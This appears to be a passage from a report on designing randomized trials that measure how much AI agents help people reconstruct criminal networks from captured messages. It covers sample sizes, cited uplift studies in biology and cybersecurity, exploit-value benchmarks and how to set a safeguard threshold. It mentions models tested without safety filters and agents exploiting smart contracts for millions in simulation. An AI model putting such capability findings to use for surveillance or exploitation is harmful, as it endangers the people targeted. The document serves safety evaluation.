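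*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, notes that incentives may dramatically affect how well participants do. If the testers pay $2 for each correct name and deduct $18 for each wrong one, participants gain from naming someone only if they are more than 90% sure. Without the deduction, they would earn the most by naming everybody in the file.

### How many people are needed?

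A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people per arm as

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference between two arms divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of detecting an effect that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which is called the trial's power.

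Suppose investigators with ordinary tools name 20 members on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If the agent adds four members, the effect size d is 0.5 and the trial needs 16 / 0.5² = 64 investigators per arm. If it adds eight, d is 1 and the trial needs 16 per arm.

Working times vary by multiples, so comparing their logarithms is better. Halving the time lowers its natural logarithm by 0.69. If the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.8, someone one standard deviation slower than typical takes about 2.2 times as long. With that spread, the effect size d is 0.69 / 0.8 = 0.87, and the trial needs about 21 people per arm.

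Some researchers recommend stricter standards. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power for safety research. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the accepted chance of a false alarm at 0.5% for new causal claims.

| Chance of a false alarm | Power | People per arm, half a standard deviation | People per arm, halving of time |
|---|---|---|---|
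| 5% | 80% | 64 | 21 |
| 5% | 95% | 104 | 35 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 107 | 36 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 159 | 53 |

Three of the four arms need people, so with 64 novices and 64 analysts in each, the trial would need 192 of each group. If a case takes two working days and checking a list takes half a day, the participants' time would cost about $230,000 at $50 an hour. The automated test would cost about $9,000 per model, so a developer could run it for every release and run the human trial only occasionally.

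Giving each person two cases, one with the agent and one without, would reduce the number of participants needed. If participants' scores with and without the agent have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 32 people instead of 128 in two separate arms. But people may learn methods from the agent and use them on the next case, so half of them should start without it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that agents saved a statistically significant amount of time in a trial with only five people, who tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers. All five were co-authors of the study, so their expectations may have influenced how they worked.

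*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against seeking statistical power at all, because uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour. Close observation would be very useful in a pilot, where it could show whether people get stuck matching aliases or choosing the next phone. But a developer deciding on safeguards also needs to know how large the effect is, and a few well-described sessions can't show that.

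### Two biology studies with different results

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the research group Active Site that was carefully designed but too small. The researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. One arm had the internet, and the other also had the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

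Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The researchers had expected success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The ratio of the two success rates could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

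Partial progress was more informative. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and an analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A reconstruction trial should therefore count the group members found, because it's possible that almost nobody will find the whole group.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, multiplying their odds of a correct answer by about four. Reconstructing a network is also computer work, so this study may be the better guide to the effect's size. But most of its tasks had short answers or involved writing code, while an investigator must track uncertain evidence for days.

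### Choosing an arrest from a partial map

*The Enemy You Can't See* (McBride and Hewitt, 2012) tested human judgment on a task closer to reconstruction. In each of 48 rounds, students saw a network of 18 criminals and chose one to arrest, earning more if that criminal had more ties. The computer picked 12, 7 or 2 of the criminals to be "monitored" and revealed all their ties. Ties between two unmonitored criminals stayed hidden.

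The best criminal to arrest is always either the monitored one with the most ties or the unmonitored one with the most visible ties. Suppose the monitored criminal has five ties, the unmonitored one has four visible ties, and any two criminals have a 15% chance of being tied. If seven criminals are monitored, the unmonitored one could have hidden ties to ten other unmonitored criminals, or 1.5 hidden ties on average. That makes 5.5 expected ties, so the unmonitored criminal is the better arrest. If 12 are monitored, there are only five other unmonitored criminals and 0.75 hidden ties on average. The expected total is then 4.75, so the monitored criminal is the better arrest.

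The students mostly followed this logic without training. They risked arresting unmonitored criminals more often when they could see less of the network, although their arrests also became less effective. Clear mistakes were common only when two criminals were monitored. In that case, some students chose an unmonitored criminal who didn't even have the most visible ties.

An agent might therefore help most when a capture reveals very little, but nobody has tested this, and an agent could make the same mistakes. The experiment also left out most of an investigator's work. Participants had no messages to interpret, and everyone in the network was a known criminal, so they could not arrest an innocent person by mistake. The reconstruction trial would include innocent people, as McBride and Hewitt suggest for later experiments, and could also copy their method of varying how much each participant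 sees.

### Counting results in money

Some security evaluations measure results in dollars. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 software flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. One agent found 12.5% of the flaws, worth $3,720. Two agents each repaired 90% of them, but one agent's repairs were worth $14,152 and the other's $14,422.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Two models that exploited the same flaw in a simulation took $1.12 million and $3.5 million, a difference that a success rate would not show. In another test, the researchers ran GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. Each attempt cost $1.22 on average, but GPT-5 found only two flaws, so each discovery cost $1,738. The average discovery was worth $1,847, leaving a profit of $109 per discovery.

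The reconstruction trial should count costs in the same way, including money spent on leads that go nowhere. Its benefits are harder to value in dollars, because a member's name has no market value and an administrator's name may help whoever is doing the surveillance more than ten other names. Dollar totals can also depend on a few cases, as in one of Xiao and colleagues' tests, where two flaws accounted for 92% of the value. Neither evaluation measured uplift, because neither gave people the same tasks under the same conditions.

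### What could make the result misleading

Models may change during the trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants two new models in the final weeks, so "access to AI" meant different things at different times. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies. One had seen a model refuse more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Developers can prevent this problem by keeping one version available throughout a trial.

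Keeping the same model version throughout makes the trial easier to interpret, but the result will still go out of date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an official British estimate from February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow by about 30% during an eight-week trial. Testers could cheaply rerun the agent-alone arm with each new model, and repeat the human arms when the agent's score rises sharply.

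Participants may also use the agent badly. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Someone doing real surveillance could practise for months. Longer training and a practice case would help, and the testers should report results separately by level of experience.

Another problem is that skilled users may refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) had this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. More developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR concluded that its results probably understated the benefit. Assigning the cases would stop participants from holding any back, but testers might still have to pay analysts well to work with only ordinary tools.

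Some participants in the group without agents may use AI anyway, sometimes by accident, because search engines now include it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and networks, but four of the 76 people assigned to work without AI still reported using it. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an amnesty after the trial, so that participants could admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

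The trial should include at least one case file too large for anyone to finish reading, because small files would hide one of the agent's main advantages. At ten seconds a message, a person could read about 5,800 messages in two working days. That covers all of a 3,000-message file but only 2% of a 300,000-message file. Real captures can be far larger, as when police collected 70 million messages from EncroChat.

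### From a result to a threshold

A developer could decide in advance that an agent needs stronger safeguards if it lets novices produce an equally complete list, at 90% precision, for a fifth of the cost or less. Suppose the trial then measures a cost ratio of 7. If costs vary as much as the working times in the earlier example, the 95% confidence interval runs from

7 × e^(−1.96 × 0.8 × √(2/n)) to 7 × e^(+1.96 × 0.8 × √(2/n))

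With 21 people per arm, the range for the true ratio is about 4.3 to 11, so the ratio could be above or below the threshold of 5. With 64 people per arm, the range is about 5.3 to 9.2, which is entirely above the threshold. A trial large enough to detect a saving may therefore be too small to show whether the saving is big enough to matter.

The same reasoning applies to a claim of safety. A measured ratio of 4 with 21 people per arm gives an interval of about 2.5 to 6.5, which doesn't establish that the agent is below the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which would require the whole plausible range to be below the threshold. The developer would also need a second threshold, for extra members found, to cover cases where no ratio can be calculated.

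Gupta and colleagues set their main threshold in advance. The model had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the measure's range, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Requiring both makes a false alarm less likely but increases the chance of missing a model that helps with only one. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of any improvement in the revision test could have come from the extra day's work.

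Some of the other cut-offs were chosen after discussion with experts, and no trial could have supplied those numbers. A cost ratio of 5 has no more scientific basis than 3 or 10. The 90% precision threshold is also a choice, and a surveiller who tolerates more wrong names might save far more.

The earlier rule for when to name a suspect can make this judgment explicit. If releasing a dangerous agent without extra safeguards would do nine times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, the developer should restrict the agent once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 10%. A trial can improve the estimate of that probability, but people who fear persecution would probably disagree with police looking for kidnappers about the size of the two harms, even if both groups accepted every result.
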